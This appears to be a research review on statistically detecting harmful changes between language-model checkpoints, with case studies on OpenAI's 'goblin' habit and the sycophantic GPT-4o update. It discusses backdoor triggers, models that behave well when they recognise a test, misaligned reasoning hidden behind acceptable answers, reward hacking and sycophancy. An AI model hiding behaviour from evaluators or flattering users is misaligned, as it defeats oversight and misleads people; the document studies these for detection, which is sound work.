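The 25% row also shows why it helps to count a known behavior. With reasoning off, the 4.7-point drop in self-interest was too small for the test to confirm. But an 8% rate of harmful advice means about 19 bad answers to 240 questions, compared with none from the baseline, and a gap that large would arise by chance less than once in 100,000 tries. A developer who suspected the medical data would have caught the problem, while one who ran only the general self-interest questions would probably have missed it.

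A little reasoning hid most of the shift. In a separate experiment at the 75% dose, the self-interest score was 21 points below the baseline with no reasoning and 5 points below it after at most 256 tokens of reasoning. Replacing the reasoning with meaningless filler, such as repeated dots, also seemed to hide some of the shift, but that result is less certain. Kaplan suggests that the training, which contained no reasoning, mainly changed how the model answers directly. Reasoning may also let the original safety training influence the answer more.

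Measurements of the model's internal activity did change. At the 75% dose, a measure associated with power-seeking had shifted 71% as far as it did at the 100% dose. However, it was a poor warning sign by itself, because training on correct advice had already shifted it about twice as far as the harmful examples then did.

### The claim of a 7.5% threshold

In *CANARY*, Parekh (2026) claims that harmful fine-tuning data leaves no visible trace in a model's output until it makes up more than 7.5% of the training set. The CANARY method passes the difference between two checkpoints' internal activations through a sparse autoencoder. On Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, it perfectly separated contaminated versions from clean ones when 1% of the medical training examples were harmful.

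The evidence that outputs show no sign of the corruption is much weaker. Parekh tested one output-based method, which exaggerates the difference between the two models' token scores and then generates text. The test used 30 prompts and counted contamination as detectable if more than 5% of the answers (at least two) were harmful. A model whose true rate of harmful answers was 5% would produce fewer than two in 30 about 55% of the time. Even zero harmful answers in 30 is compatible with a true rate as high as 9.5%.

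The amplification could also garble the text it was supposed to expose. In a comparison of generation methods, harm was highest at a setting where perplexity reached 1.8 million, which indicates gibberish. In another experiment, a model trained on 5% harmful data had a harm rate of 70% before Parekh suppressed the responsible features. That is hard to reconcile with a 7.5% threshold unless the prompts or generation settings differed.

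Parekh didn't run a length test, an MMD test or log-probability tracking on the checkpoints, so the results don't show that every output-based method would miss contamination below the threshold. The KL divergence between the two models' token probabilities did as well as CANARY on a different task, telling harmful prompts from harmless ones (both had an AUC of 0.96).

Kaplan's results don't settle whether Parekh's claim is true. At a dose of 7.5%, the self-interest score with reasoning on did not change, but the published scores with reasoning off start at a dose of 25%. Testing Parekh's claim would require thousands of responses from each checkpoint, without amplification, and a null test on the clean model.

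### Behavior that needs a trigger

All the sample sizes above assume that some test prompts can produce the corrupted behavior. If no test prompt contains a backdoor's trigger and the model is otherwise unchanged, both checkpoints have the same output distribution on every prompt in the set. The true MMD is then zero for any kernel, and the chance of an alarm equals the false positive rate, however many responses the tester collects.

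Real training usually changes other behavior too, and a test can detect those side effects. Kaplan cites a 2025 study by Zanbaghi and colleagues that detected planted behaviors from changes in a model's answers to a fixed set of questions, but this kind of detection doesn't reveal what triggers the behavior.

Replayed real prompts could contain the trigger by chance. If one prompt in 10,000 contains it, a random sample needs about 30,000 prompts to have a 95% chance of including at least one that does. A sample of that size would contain about three triggered prompts on average, which is too few to raise an alarm even when the check counts a known behavior.

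A trigger can be an ordinary feature of the task or settings, not just a secret phrase. In a 2025 study by Dickson that Kaplan describes, nine open models fine-tuned on insecure code gave misaligned answers 0.68% of the time, and the rate doubled when the prompt asked for a structured data format. The reasoning switch had a similar effect in Kaplan's experiment. In the study by MacDiarmid and colleagues, the model that had learned to cheat misbehaved on agent tasks but not in chat. Developers can't try every phrase, but they can run the same prompts with reasoning on and off, in several output formats, and with and without tools.

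Sensitivity also depends on which part of the response is compared. MacDiarmid and colleagues found that 40% to 80% of their model's misaligned responses had misaligned reasoning followed by an acceptable final answer. A comparison of final answers would have missed those cases. Kaplan looked for the same pattern in Qwen and found it in fewer than 2% of replies.

### Models that recognize a test

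A model that behaves well whenever it recognizes a test weakens the comparison in a similar way. Let *r* be the rate of some bad behavior in ordinary use and *a* the share of test prompts that the model recognizes. If it never misbehaves on those prompts, the test measures

measured rate = (1 − a) × r

If *a* is 80% for both checkpoints, a rise of 10 percentage points in ordinary use shows up as a rise of 2 points.

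The result is more misleading if the update also changes how often the model recognizes tests. Suppose the bad behavior rises from 4% to 12% while recognition rises from 50% to 90%. The measured rate falls from 2% to 1.2%, so the newer checkpoint looks safer even though the bad behavior has tripled. A null test can't reveal this, because two samples from the same model recognize tests at the same rate.

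Two judging models gave Kaplan's questions an average of 6 out of 7 for how likely they were to come from a test. But answers to the questions that looked most like tests shifted no less than answers to the others. Explicit mentions of being tested also had no clear connection with the results. The original Qwen and its medical versions mentioned being tested in their reasoning on 11% to 15% of questions. When Kaplan instead put 100 harmful exchanges in the original model's prompt, it mentioned being tested on 75% of questions, but its answers did not shift.

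This is reassuring about accidental changes in two small models, but it is little evidence about a model that deliberately hides a change. Kaplan suggests drawing test questions unpredictably from real use and examining the model's internal activity, but did not test either as a defense.

### What a missing alarm proves

The absence of an alarm is stronger evidence against a fault when the test has more power. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that a training run contains a certain fault, and the test has a false positive rate of 5%. If the test's power against that fault is 20%, seeing no alarm lowers the probability only to 8.6%. If its power is 95%, the probability falls to 0.6%.

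Research on compressed models shows how often statistical power is too low. Companies that compress a model often compare benchmark scores to show that little has changed. In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh (2026) collected 1,707 comparisons from public records that list which questions each model answered correctly. The share of questions that only one model got right was typically about five times the difference in their scores, because most gains and losses canceled out. The two scores were identical in 145 comparisons, but in 128 of those the models got different questions right.

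In one experiment, Singh compared two compression methods, GPTQ and AWQ, on Qwen2.5-7B. Their average scores on 1,000 grade-school math problems differed by only 0.58 percentage points, but 9.1% of the answers were right only with GPTQ and 8.5% only with AWQ. Because the two methods disagreed this often, a single comparison on 1,000 problems has only about a one-in-three chance of detecting a true difference of 2 points. Reaching 80% power would take about 3,500 problems.

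Showing that two checkpoints are equivalent is a separate task. The tester has to choose a margin in advance, then show that the difference is smaller than the margin in both directions, usually with two one-sided tests (TOST). Singh calculates that a margin of 2 points needs 2,730 problems here. That is probably too few, because Singh's formula allows for failure in only one direction. With 2,730 problems, the power is about 60% when the true difference is zero. Reaching the intended 80% would take about 3,800 problems.

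Most of the public comparisons showed neither a significant difference nor equivalence within 2 points. This was true of 69% of the older ones, which mainly involved models compressed by volunteers, and 78% of those involving newer releases from one vendor. The newer compressed models changed fewer answers, but smaller changes are also harder to detect.

Singh's audit of published claims is less damning. Of 16 eligible claims that a compressed model matched its original, none stated a margin in advance, and five reported too little to assess. Only one of the remaining 11 used fewer questions than Singh's formula requires, and a slightly different assumption about disagreement reversed that result. Singh had earlier counted four such claims but withdrew that figure. A corrected formula would raise the required number of questions for all 11.

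A developer who mainly fears a loss of accuracy can get more power from a one-sided test. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (2026) uses a one-sided version of McNemar's test, which checks only whether the newer model loses more often than it wins. If the result is not significant, the developer still needs an equivalence test to claim that nothing important changed.

Such a claim should include a limit and the conditions it applies to. In Kaplan's results, the 75% version of Qwen with reasoning on was within 2.9 points of the baseline on self-interest, but that limit does not apply to the same weights with reasoning off. For a behavior that never appears in a sample of *n* independent responses, the upper limit on its rate is roughly 3/*n*. Finding no cases in 1,000 responses rules out a rate above about 0.3%, but a rate just below that could still mean thousands of cases a day in a service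 that answers millions of prompts daily.

### Tests on real training bugs

No published experiment appears to have run these text comparisons on language-model checkpoints from before and after a real bug in training code. The closest controlled test found used simulated robots. In *Detecting Silent Faults at the Environment–Trainer Boundary in Reinforcement Learning*, Gou and Lu (2026) introduced faults into the data passing between a simulated environment and the program that trains the controller. They replaced rewards with zeros, delayed observations by a step, swapped values between environments and marked the ends of episodes wrongly. They varied the extent of each fault from a single value to every value.

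The first two checks used the learning curve. One tested whether the reward had risen by a fixed amount, and the other compared the final reward with those of ten fault-free runs. When a fault affected up to 10% of the values, the first check caught at most one run in ten on each of the four tasks. The second caught at most 21% of runs unless every value was wrong. Ordinary variation between random seeds explains much of the low detection rate. On three of the tasks, changing the seed moved the final reward more than corrupting one value did.

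When Gou and Lu replaced every reward with zero, the logged reward on two tasks was the highest possible score, because rewards on those tasks are normally negative. On one of them, a pendulum task, the controllers actually scored between −1,196 and −1,639.

However, most of the missed faults did little harm. Of the 728 runs with a fault that passed both curve checks, 723 performed about as well as fault-free runs when Gou and Lu tested the final controllers in a clean environment. The controllers' weights almost always differed from those of a fault-free run with the same seed, so the faults had usually affected training. Gou and Lu caution that missed faults may not be as harmless with harder tasks or sparser rewards.

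Comparing logs directly worked much better. Gou and Lu logged each step on both sides of the connection and checked for differences. This caught all 585 faulty runs they tried it on and raised no alarm on the fault-free ones. It added a median of 3% to training time on the pendulum task. But the comparison only shows whether data arrived intact, so it would miss a reward function that computes the wrong sign, because both logs would contain the same wrong number.

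Language-model developers have reported related faults, in which the reward code accidentally graded the model's chain of thought (its written reasoning). Developers try to avoid this because it could teach a model to write reasoning that looks good but no longer shows what the model is doing. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes an error that exposed about 8% of chains of thought to the reward function. The error affected Anthropic's Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 models and went unnoticed for a long time.

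In *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL*, OpenAI looked for the effects of similar errors. It found no clear loss in how well the reasoning could be monitored, but could not rule out effects that are harder to measure. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* estimates that the evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern the incident would otherwise have caused. OpenAI already knew about the errors and which property they might have damaged, so its investigation doesn't show whether a routine comparison of checkpoints would have found them.

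## How often are the alarms false?

Two kinds of alarm can waste an engineer's time. A chance alarm occurs when both checkpoints have the same output distribution but the two samples happen to differ by more than the threshold. An alarm on a harmless change occurs when the output distribution did change, but the developer intended the change or has no reason to care about it.

A false positive rate limits only chance alarms. It promises nothing about checkpoints with ordinary training between them, whose outputs nearly always differ.

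Testing again with fresh responses helps to separate chance alarms from alarms on harmless changes. At a 5% false positive rate, a chance alarm goes away 95% of the time. An alarm on a harmless change tends to come back, and collecting more responses makes it more likely to. If an alarm comes back, somebody has to read the responses to find out whether the change matters.

### Many measures and rare faults

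If a team compares two identical checkpoints on 20 independent measures, such as response length and refusal rate, and tests each one at the 5% level, the probability of no alarms is 0.95²⁰, or 36%. The team therefore has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm. Real measures are correlated, which usually makes this figure somewhat lower.

In the second example, one checkpoint in 200 has a corrupted objective. The team runs a single test with 80% power and a 5% false positive rate. Over 10,000 checkpoints, the results would be about as follows.

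| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupted | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Healthy | 498 | 9,452 | 9,950 |

Of the 538 alarms, 40 are real, or about 7%. An alarm still makes corruption about 15 times as likely as before the test, so it is worth investigating, but the engineers will investigate about 12 healthy checkpoints for every corrupted one. If they ran all 20 measures and investigated whenever any of them raised an alarm, fewer than 1% of the alarms would be real, even if one measure had 80% power against the fault.

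Increasing the test's power hardly helps, since even catching every corrupted checkpoint would raise the share of real alarms only from 7% to 9%. Cutting the false positive rate to 0.1% while keeping the power at 80% would raise that share to 80%. For a simple comparison of two rates, this takes only about 2.2 times as many responses. The team could also retest just the flagged checkpoints with fresh responses. The retest would flag 32 corrupted and 25 healthy checkpoints, so 56% of the remaining alarms would be real, but it would miss eight corrupted checkpoints that the first test had caught.

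These calculations assume that the outputs of healthy checkpoints haven't changed at all. If a test is as likely to flag routine training as a fault, the probability of corruption after an alarm is still one in 200, and a stricter significance threshold may not raise it.

### Correcting for many tests

The Bonferroni correction divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. With 20 measures, the threshold for each is 0.25% instead of 5%, which keeps the probability of any alarm occurring by chance at or below 5%, whether or not the measures are independent. The correction also reduces statistical power. A measure that had an 80% chance of detecting a given change now has a 41% chance, and needs about 1.9 times as many responses to get back to 80%.

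A less strict method, from Benjamini and Hochberg, limits the expected share of chance alarms among all the alarms. The tester sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with 0.05/20, the second with 2 × 0.05/20, and so on. The test flags every measure up to the last one that passes. If the three smallest p-values are 0.001, 0.004 and 0.006 and the others are large, Bonferroni flags only the first, while this method flags all three. It suits a search through thousands of words, where the tester can accept a few false leads. But an alarm on a harmless change counts as correct, so most of the flagged changes may be unimportant.

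### Resampling whole questions

A statistical test also raises too many false alarms if it treats answers to paraphrases of one question as independent. Kaplan's self-interest test asks 30 questions in six paraphrases each, which gives 180 answers per checkpoint. In the extreme case where all six paraphrases of a question always get the same answer, the 180 answers contain no more information than 30. Treating them as independent then makes the standard error about 2.4 times too small and raises the false positive rate from 5% to 42%.

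Kaplan avoids this by resampling whole questions. The method draws 30 questions at random from the original 30, allowing repeats, and keeps all six paraphrases of each one. It then recalculates the difference between the checkpoints. After thousands of repetitions, the spread of the results gives the standard error.

The problem seems to be common. Kaplan cites a 2026 study by Messing, who found that typical evaluations of language models report standard errors 40% to 60% too small. Understating standard errors by that much would raise a nominal 5% false positive rate to between 24% and 43%.

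### Thresholds from healthy checkpoints

Some monitors use a fixed alarm threshold regardless of sample size. In *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, Raj Shekhar Singh (2026) simulated 30 days of monitoring on a standard table of personal and income data. Every day's batch was drawn from the same data as the reference, so any alarm was false. One detector was the population stability index, which measures how differently two samples fall into a set of bins and by convention raises an alarm above 0.2. It raised an alarm on all 30 days with 50 samples a day, on 29 days with 100, on 1.6 days on average with 200, and on none with 300.

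Sampling noise explains the early alarms. With ten bins and 50 samples, it alone gives an average index of about 0.18 for one column, and this table had 14 columns. MMD raised an alarm on less than half a day in 30 on average, but it also detected almost none of the shifts that Singh deliberately added, so a low false alarm rate is of little use without a measurement of power.

Singh writes that the Bonferroni correction greatly reduced false alarms, but the paper's tables list the same counts with and without it. The paper also uses a corrected threshold of 0.007, although correcting for 14 columns would require 0.0036. The simulation is therefore good evidence about small batches but not about the correction.

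A developer can instead set the threshold using earlier checkpoints. For example, the developer could measure the difference between successive checkpoints in 19 pairs that people have examined and found healthy, then raise an alarm only when a new pair shows a larger difference than all 19. If a new healthy pair is like the old ones, it has a one in 20 chance of raising the alarm, so the false positive rate is 5%. This rate covers false alarms caused by routine, harmless changes from training as well as those caused by chance.

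A lower false alarm rate requires a longer history: a rate of 1% requires 99 healthy pairs, and the 0.1% in the earlier example requires 999. The pairs also have to be comparable, with similar numbers of training steps between checkpoints. A threshold from one stage of training would probably be too low at the start of the next, when a new objective changes the outputs more than usual. An undetected fault among the pairs would make the threshold too high.

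Reference data that are too narrow cause the opposite problem. *Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026) describes a test of monitors for safety classifiers. One monitor tracked how often the classifier had low confidence. That rate was 6.1% in the data used to set the threshold and 7.3% in live traffic with no drift, and the monitor raised an alarm on all 90 drift-free streams. The streams were variations on the same traffic, so the 90 alarms amount to a single failure repeated. Still, an ordinary difference of about one percentage point made the monitor useless. A threshold for a model behind an API likewise has to allow for normal day-to-day variation in the model's output.

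### Betting on each new response

The usual significance test assumes that the tester chose the sample size in advance. But people often test a few hundred responses, then collect more and test again if the result isn't significant. Each test adds another opportunity for a false alarm. When comparing two averages, testing at 5% after each of ten equal batches raises the overall false positive rate to about 19%.

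The auditing test by Richter and colleagues allows repeated looks. It treats the comparison as a series of bets against the claim that the models behave alike:

1. Both models respond to the same prompt, and a scoring program rates each response from 0 to 1, for instance for toxicity.
2. A small neural network φ, trained only on earlier responses, turns each score into a number between −½ and ½. It learns to give higher numbers to scores that are more typical of the original model.
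3. The test starts with a wealth of 1 and multiplies it by 1 + φ(b) − φ(b′), where *b* is the original model's score and *b′* is the updated model's.
4. If the wealth reaches 1/α, where α is the chosen false positive rate, the test raises an alarm. For 5%, this threshold is 20.
5. Otherwise, the network trains on all the scores so far and the test continues. It can also take prompts in batches.

In an invented example, the network gives 0.2 to harmless responses and −0.2 to toxic ones. When the original model's response is harmless and the updated model's is toxic, the wealth is multiplied by 1.4. In the reverse case it is multiplied by 0.6, and if both responses are of the same kind, it stays the same. After nine cases of the first kind and none of the reverse, the wealth has grown from 1 to 20.7, and the test raises an alarm.

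If the two models' scores have the same distribution, the average multiplier is exactly 1 whatever the network has learned, so the game is fair. The wealth can still reach 20 by luck, but the probability is at most 5%. If it were higher, a bettor who always stopped at 20 would average more than 20 × 0.05 = 1, which is impossible in a fair game. This limit, known as Ville's inequality, applies to the whole run, so the tester can check the wealth after every response. The game is fair only if the network sets each bet before it receives the scores.

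To measure the test's power, Richter and colleagues fine-tuned three open models, each with 7 to 8 billion weights, on unsafe answers and saved ten checkpoints of each. They ran the test 48 times on every checkpoint, with up to 2,000 samples per run. It detected the least altered checkpoints in almost 80% of runs and needed fewer samples for the others. When the team added random noise to the toxicity scores, the test needed more samples to reach the same detection rates.

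False alarms stayed below 5% in the null test on the original models. The team also compared each of the ten altered Llama checkpoints with itself, using 24 runs per checkpoint. One checkpoint had two false alarms (8%), and the other nine had none. Two false alarms in 240 runs is well within the guarantee.

The team also ran a K-S test after every batch of 25 samples. Over 72 runs on unchanged models, it raised four false alarms and the betting test raised one. That difference is too small to establish much, so the mathematical argument is better evidence for the betting test than this experiment is.

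### How the tolerance enters

At zero tolerance, the guarantee still covers only chance alarms. A tolerance ε extends it to small changes by charging a fee on every bet:

multiplier = (1 + φ(b) − φ(b′)) / e^ε

Richter and colleagues define the distance between two models as the largest average value of φ(b) − φ(b′) that any allowed network can achieve. If this distance is at most ε, the average multiplier is at most (1 + ε)/e^ε, which is never above 1. The probability of an alarm is then at most 5%, even if the outputs have changed.

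The fee can also hide changes larger than ε. In another invented example, the original model gives toxic responses to 10% of prompts and the updated model to 20%, independently of each other. The distance is just under 0.1. Even with the best possible bets, the wealth grows by only about 2% per prompt, because a percentage loss reduces the wealth by more than an equal percentage gain restores. With no tolerance, the wealth reaches 20 after roughly 150 prompts, and with an ε of 0.0038 it takes about 190. With an ε of 0.05, the fee is larger than the growth, so the wealth shrinks and the test will probably never raise an alarm, although the true distance is almost twice the tolerance. The published proof that the test eventually detects a change assumes that the bets still make money after the fee, which they don't here.

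In the toxicity experiments on five fine-tuned versions of Llama 3 8B, the test detected changes less often as the tolerance rose. Once the tolerance exceeded a version's estimated distance from the original, no more than 5% of runs should have raised an alarm. For one version, the test raised three alarms in 24 runs at two of the settings. Chance could explain this, since a true rate of 5% would produce three or more alarms about 12% of the time. The estimated distance could also be too low. For two of the checkpoints trained on unsafe answers, the estimate kept rising as the team added prompts, until it had used the whole set.

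For another experiment, the team set the tolerance by measuring how much a different prompt changes the quality of a model's translations. Adding worked examples to the prompt raised Llama 3 8B's average BLEU score, which measures overlap with a reference translation, from 0.168 to 0.177. This gave a tolerance of 0.0072. The team then used the test to compare Llama 3 8B with Aya-23-8B, a multilingual model that scored 0.297. The test detected the difference in nearly all of 32 runs after 100 samples. It flagged this improvement because it detects changes in either direction.

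With larger models, the same rule gave a tolerance of 0.0604, more than eight times as large, because adding examples to the prompt raised Llama 3 70B's score from 0.079 to 0.121. In ten runs with up to 600 samples, the test found no difference beyond that tolerance between Llama 3 70B without examples and Aya-23-35B, even though Aya's score of 0.123 was 55% higher. A rule that sounds reasonable can therefore set a tolerance too wide for the test to detect a large change if the model is very sensitive to its prompt.

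A tolerance is also harder to set for several behaviors at once, because the method allows only one tolerance for all the scores. A tester who wants to accept a large change in length but only a small one in toxicity has to run separate tests and apply a correction such as Bonferroni's.

### The dispute over GPT-4

In 2023, researchers agreed that GPT-4's outputs had changed but disagreed over whether the model had become less capable. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. On a survey of 1,506 opinion questions, 27% of GPT-3.5's answers changed between versions. Running the March version twice changed only 2.8% of the answers, and running the June version twice changed 7.0%, so chance could not explain the difference. GPT-4 changed more obviously, answering 97.6% of the questions in March but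 only 22.1% in June.

The result that drew the most attention came from the first version of the study, in which the researchers asked GPT-4 whether each of 500 numbers was prime. Its accuracy fell from 97.6% to 2.4%, which Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* described as a complete reversal.

But all 500 numbers were prime, so a model that always answered "yes" would have scored 100%. In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) tried 500 composite numbers and found that the March version almost always called them prime, while the June version almost always called them composite. They concluded that neither version was testing for divisors. Fine-tuning had changed the default guess, and the original researchers had mistaken this for a loss of ability.

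The revised study adds 500 composite numbers, and GPT-4's accuracy on the mixed set falls from 84.0% to 51.1%. If the March version still got 97.6% of the primes right, it must have got about 70% of the composites right, which doesn't fit the claim that it nearly always guessed "prime". The choice of composites probably explains the conflict. Narayanan and Kapoor used products of two primes above 30. Chen and colleagues drew theirs at random from all composites between 1,000 and 20,000, many of which are even or end in 5. The March version could apparently recognize composites with small factors but not those with only large ones.

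Much of the drop came from how the model responded to a prompt to reason step by step. Its answers averaged 638 characters in March but four in June, because it just said yes or no. When the researchers didn't ask for reasoning, accuracy fell only from 59.6% to 51.0%. Chen and colleagues interpret this as a decline in following instructions. The critics see it as a change in behavior, which leaves open whether a different prompt would bring back the better answers.

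The two sides also disagreed about code. On 50 programming problems, the share of GPT-4's solutions that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10%, mainly because the June version added formatting marks around the code. Narayanan and Kapoor objected that the test penalized an attempt to be more helpful and that nobody had checked whether the code was correct. In the revised study, the researchers removed the extra text and found that the share of correct solutions had risen from 52% to 70%. They still consider the formatting a problem because the prompt asked for code only. The new marks were a fault for a company whose software ran the output automatically, but harmless to someone reading the code in a chat window.

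The parties disagreed less on the broader question than the headlines suggested. Zou told Scientific American that it was very hard to say whether either model was getting better or worse overall. OpenAI acknowledged that performance on some tasks might have declined. Narayanan and Kapoor accepted that behavior had changed and that this could break products built on the model. Willison (2023), a programmer who doubted the reports of decline, suggested that the lack of release notes might be the more important issue. A list of intended changes would at least have let outsiders set aside the alarms that those changes explained.

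### Alert fatigue and the missing measurements

Engineers who run other kinds of machine-learning systems have long dealt with frequent false alarms. Shankar, Garcia and colleagues (2024), in *We Have No Idea How Models will Behave in Production until Production*, interviewed 18 of them in 2021 and 2022. Many had set alerts on every input and prediction. When there were too many measures, the engineers grew tired of the alerts and silenced some, which risked missing real declines in performance. One said of the alerts that "90% of them aren't immediate", but this is one person's estimate, and an alert that isn't urgent may still be correct.

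Another engineer said that nobody knew where to set the thresholds. New staff at one company found their first on-call shifts so confusing that they shadowed a colleague until they recognized the usual patterns. The company was working on a model to decide which alerts to show, based on how often engineers had acted on each type before. This could reduce the workload, but if a rare fault triggers the same type of alert as hundreds of harmless changes, the model may learn to hide that type. The experienced engineers in the study preferred to see all the alerts and filter them themselves.

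*Understanding Practitioners' Perspectives on Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (2025), a broader survey of 91 practitioners, also found that alert thresholds were hard to set and that monitoring caused alert fatigue. Neither study measured a false alarm rate, which would require investigating every alert and recording its cause.

Such measurements are rare across the field. Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production*, reviewed 94 academic and industry sources, 78 of which presented a monitoring method or tool. Forty-five of the 78 gave no formal evaluation, 24 reported tests offline or under controlled conditions, and only nine evaluated monitoring in live use. The gap was especially clear for generative AI, where most evidence came from outside academic publishing, including vendors' own claims.

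Most false positive rates for language models come from experiments in which the researchers knew that nothing had changed, such as those of Richter and colleagues or Kaplan's null test. These experiments measure chance alarms. Chauvin and colleagues monitored live services, but the companies confirmed almost none of the suspected changes. Nobody seems to have published a record that sorts the alarms from a language model's successive checkpoints into faults, harmless changes and chance. Without one, a developer can calculate how many chance alarms to expect but can only guess how many of the rest will matter.

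## Did these checks catch known failures?

These checks mostly did not catch the known failures. In the best-documented cases, people noticed a problem first, and engineers then used counts to measure the change and trace its source. OpenAI has published accounts of two failures caused by faulty rewards, and Anthropic of two episodes in which the weights were fine but the software around them was faulty. Neither company describes running a word count or a two-sample test on the old and new versions before release, so we can only infer what such a check would have found.

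### OpenAI's goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces an odd verbal habit through several model releases. After GPT-5.1 came out in November 2025, users complained that ChatGPT had become overfamiliar, and OpenAI began checking the model for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had come across the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked the team to include them. The count showed that ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen 175% since the launch, and its use of "gremlin" 52%.

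The increase in mentions of "goblin" did not look especially alarming at the time. OpenAI has not published the underlying rates, but a rare word can nearly triple in frequency and still be rare. If "goblin" had gone from 4 to 11 mentions per 100,000 responses (invented figures), few users would have seen it.

Staff and users both noticed a larger rise with GPT-5.4. This time OpenAI split the mentions by personality, a setting that lets users choose ChatGPT's style. The "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins. Per response, it used the word about 78 times as often as the rest of ChatGPT. Its system prompt, which called for playful language, explained some of this difference. But mentions had grown from release to release, so OpenAI suspected that training also contributed.

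The team used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to compare how the reward signals in reinforcement learning scored outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" and outputs for the same task that did not. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out because it scored outputs with those words higher in 76.2% of the datasets. OpenAI does not report the number of datasets or how much higher the scores were. The smallest number of datasets that yields 76.2% is 21, with 16 in favor. If the datasets were independent, a split at least that uneven would arise by chance about 3% of the time, and less often if there were more datasets.

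The reward applied only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but OpenAI found that mentions of creatures rose during training by nearly the same proportion with and without the prompt. OpenAI attributes this to a feedback loop in which some rewarded responses contained creature words, model-generated text went into later supervised fine-tuning, and the model then used the words even more. A search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data found many mentions of goblins and gremlins, as well as raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, while most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

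OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, removed the reward and filtered the training data, but GPT-5.5 had already begun training. GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy setting, yet it used the words more than GPT-5.4 did. Employees who tested it in Codex noticed immediately, and OpenAI added an instruction telling the model not to mention such creatures unless they were relevant. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* quotes the instruction in full, and Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* describes how people outside the company found it. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI’s ‘goblin’ problem*, people using GPT-5.5 with OpenClaw, a tool for delegating tasks to autonomous agents, were the first to remark on the habit in public.

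An automatic scan of the whole vocabulary would very probably have flagged "goblin" in November. Detecting a 175% rise with 80% power takes about 10 occurrences of the word in the older model's text, or about 44 after a Bonferroni correction for 50,000 words. ChatGPT almost certainly produces that many quickly. But a new release changes the frequency of many words, so "goblin" would have been one entry in a long list. OpenAI had the 175% figure in November and set it aside, so it might have done the same with an earlier alarm.

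Splitting the November count by personality might have been more persuasive, if the habit was already concentrated in Nerdy by then. The comparison of rewards could probably have been done earlier too, since it needs only the outputs and scores from training. A developer could run it for every word and list, for each reward, the words whose outputs tend to score higher on the same task. Many would be words that correct answers tend to contain, but "goblin" would be hard to explain that way. The KL and reward curves probably wouldn't have helped, because a rare habit adds so little to either. OpenAI contrasts the goblins with bugs that show up in an evaluation or a training metric.

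Developers could now test their checks on an imitation of this fault. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) includes a dataset of Qwen3-4B's responses to prompts from Tülu 3's training data. The system prompt used to generate them copies the Nerdy wording and adds an instruction to always include a goblin. Every response mentions one, presumably a much higher rate than OpenAI's reward produced. Mixing a small share of the dataset into ordinary training data would create a known change for a word scan to detect.

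### The GPT-4o update that flattered its users

Counting worked on the goblins because the problem was the word itself. Flattery is harder to count because, as Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Verbal tics in frontier language models*, phrase counts measure only surface language. To identify sycophancy (unwarranted agreement or praise), somebody has to compare what the model endorsed with what the situation warranted.

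OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged impulsive actions. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including an extra reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment is that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

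Before the release, OpenAI ran offline evaluations, had experts try the model, and gave it to a small number of users in an A/B test. The evaluations generally looked good and the users seemed to like the model, but some experts felt its behavior was slightly off. OpenAI had no sycophancy evaluation in its release process. It relied on the users' reactions and released the model, a decision it now calls wrong.

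Accounts differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI writes that its testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy and that some were more concerned about tone and style. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found this version too sycophantic and warned against releasing it, but management approved it to prioritize engagement. In both accounts, people sensed the problem before any metric showed it.

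The rollout finished on Friday, April 25. VentureBeat reported that users, including Emmett Shear, who was briefly OpenAI's chief executive, complained publicly over the following days. By Sunday OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the system prompt that night and began a full rollback on Monday.

An A/B test avoids most of the confounders that distort a before-and-after comparison, but it can't help if what it measures is part of the fault. This one relied on thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. The update had trained the model partly on thumbs ratings, so a good result showed mainly that the training had worked. Wu and colleagues summarize two studies that make this outcome less surprising. In experiments with 2,405 people, advice that validated participants made them less willing to repair a conflict, but they preferred and trusted the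 assistant that gave it. In the other study, after researchers fine-tuned five models to sound warmer, error rates on consequential tasks rose by 10 to 30 percentage points while standard benchmark scores stayed about the same.

A check that measured how often the model agreed with users would probably have caught the update. The tester could give both versions a set of bad plans and false claims and count how many each endorses. If the rate rose from 10% to 20% (invented figures), about 200 answers from each version would give 80% power to detect the change. VibeCheck, which had been available since 2024, might have described the change even if nobody suspected flattery, though nobody seems to have tried it on these two versions. A general two-sample test would almost certainly have flagged the update, but it would presumably also have flagged every other update to GPT-4o's personality.

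The older version was also a flawed baseline. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, report that in March, a month before the update, OpenAI's leaders were receiving puzzling emails from people who were having "incredible conversations" with ChatGPT. The Decoder reports that the March version, which OpenAI restored, also had sycophancy problems. A comparison of checkpoints measures only change, so it would not flag a sycophantic model whose predecessor was just as sycophantic.

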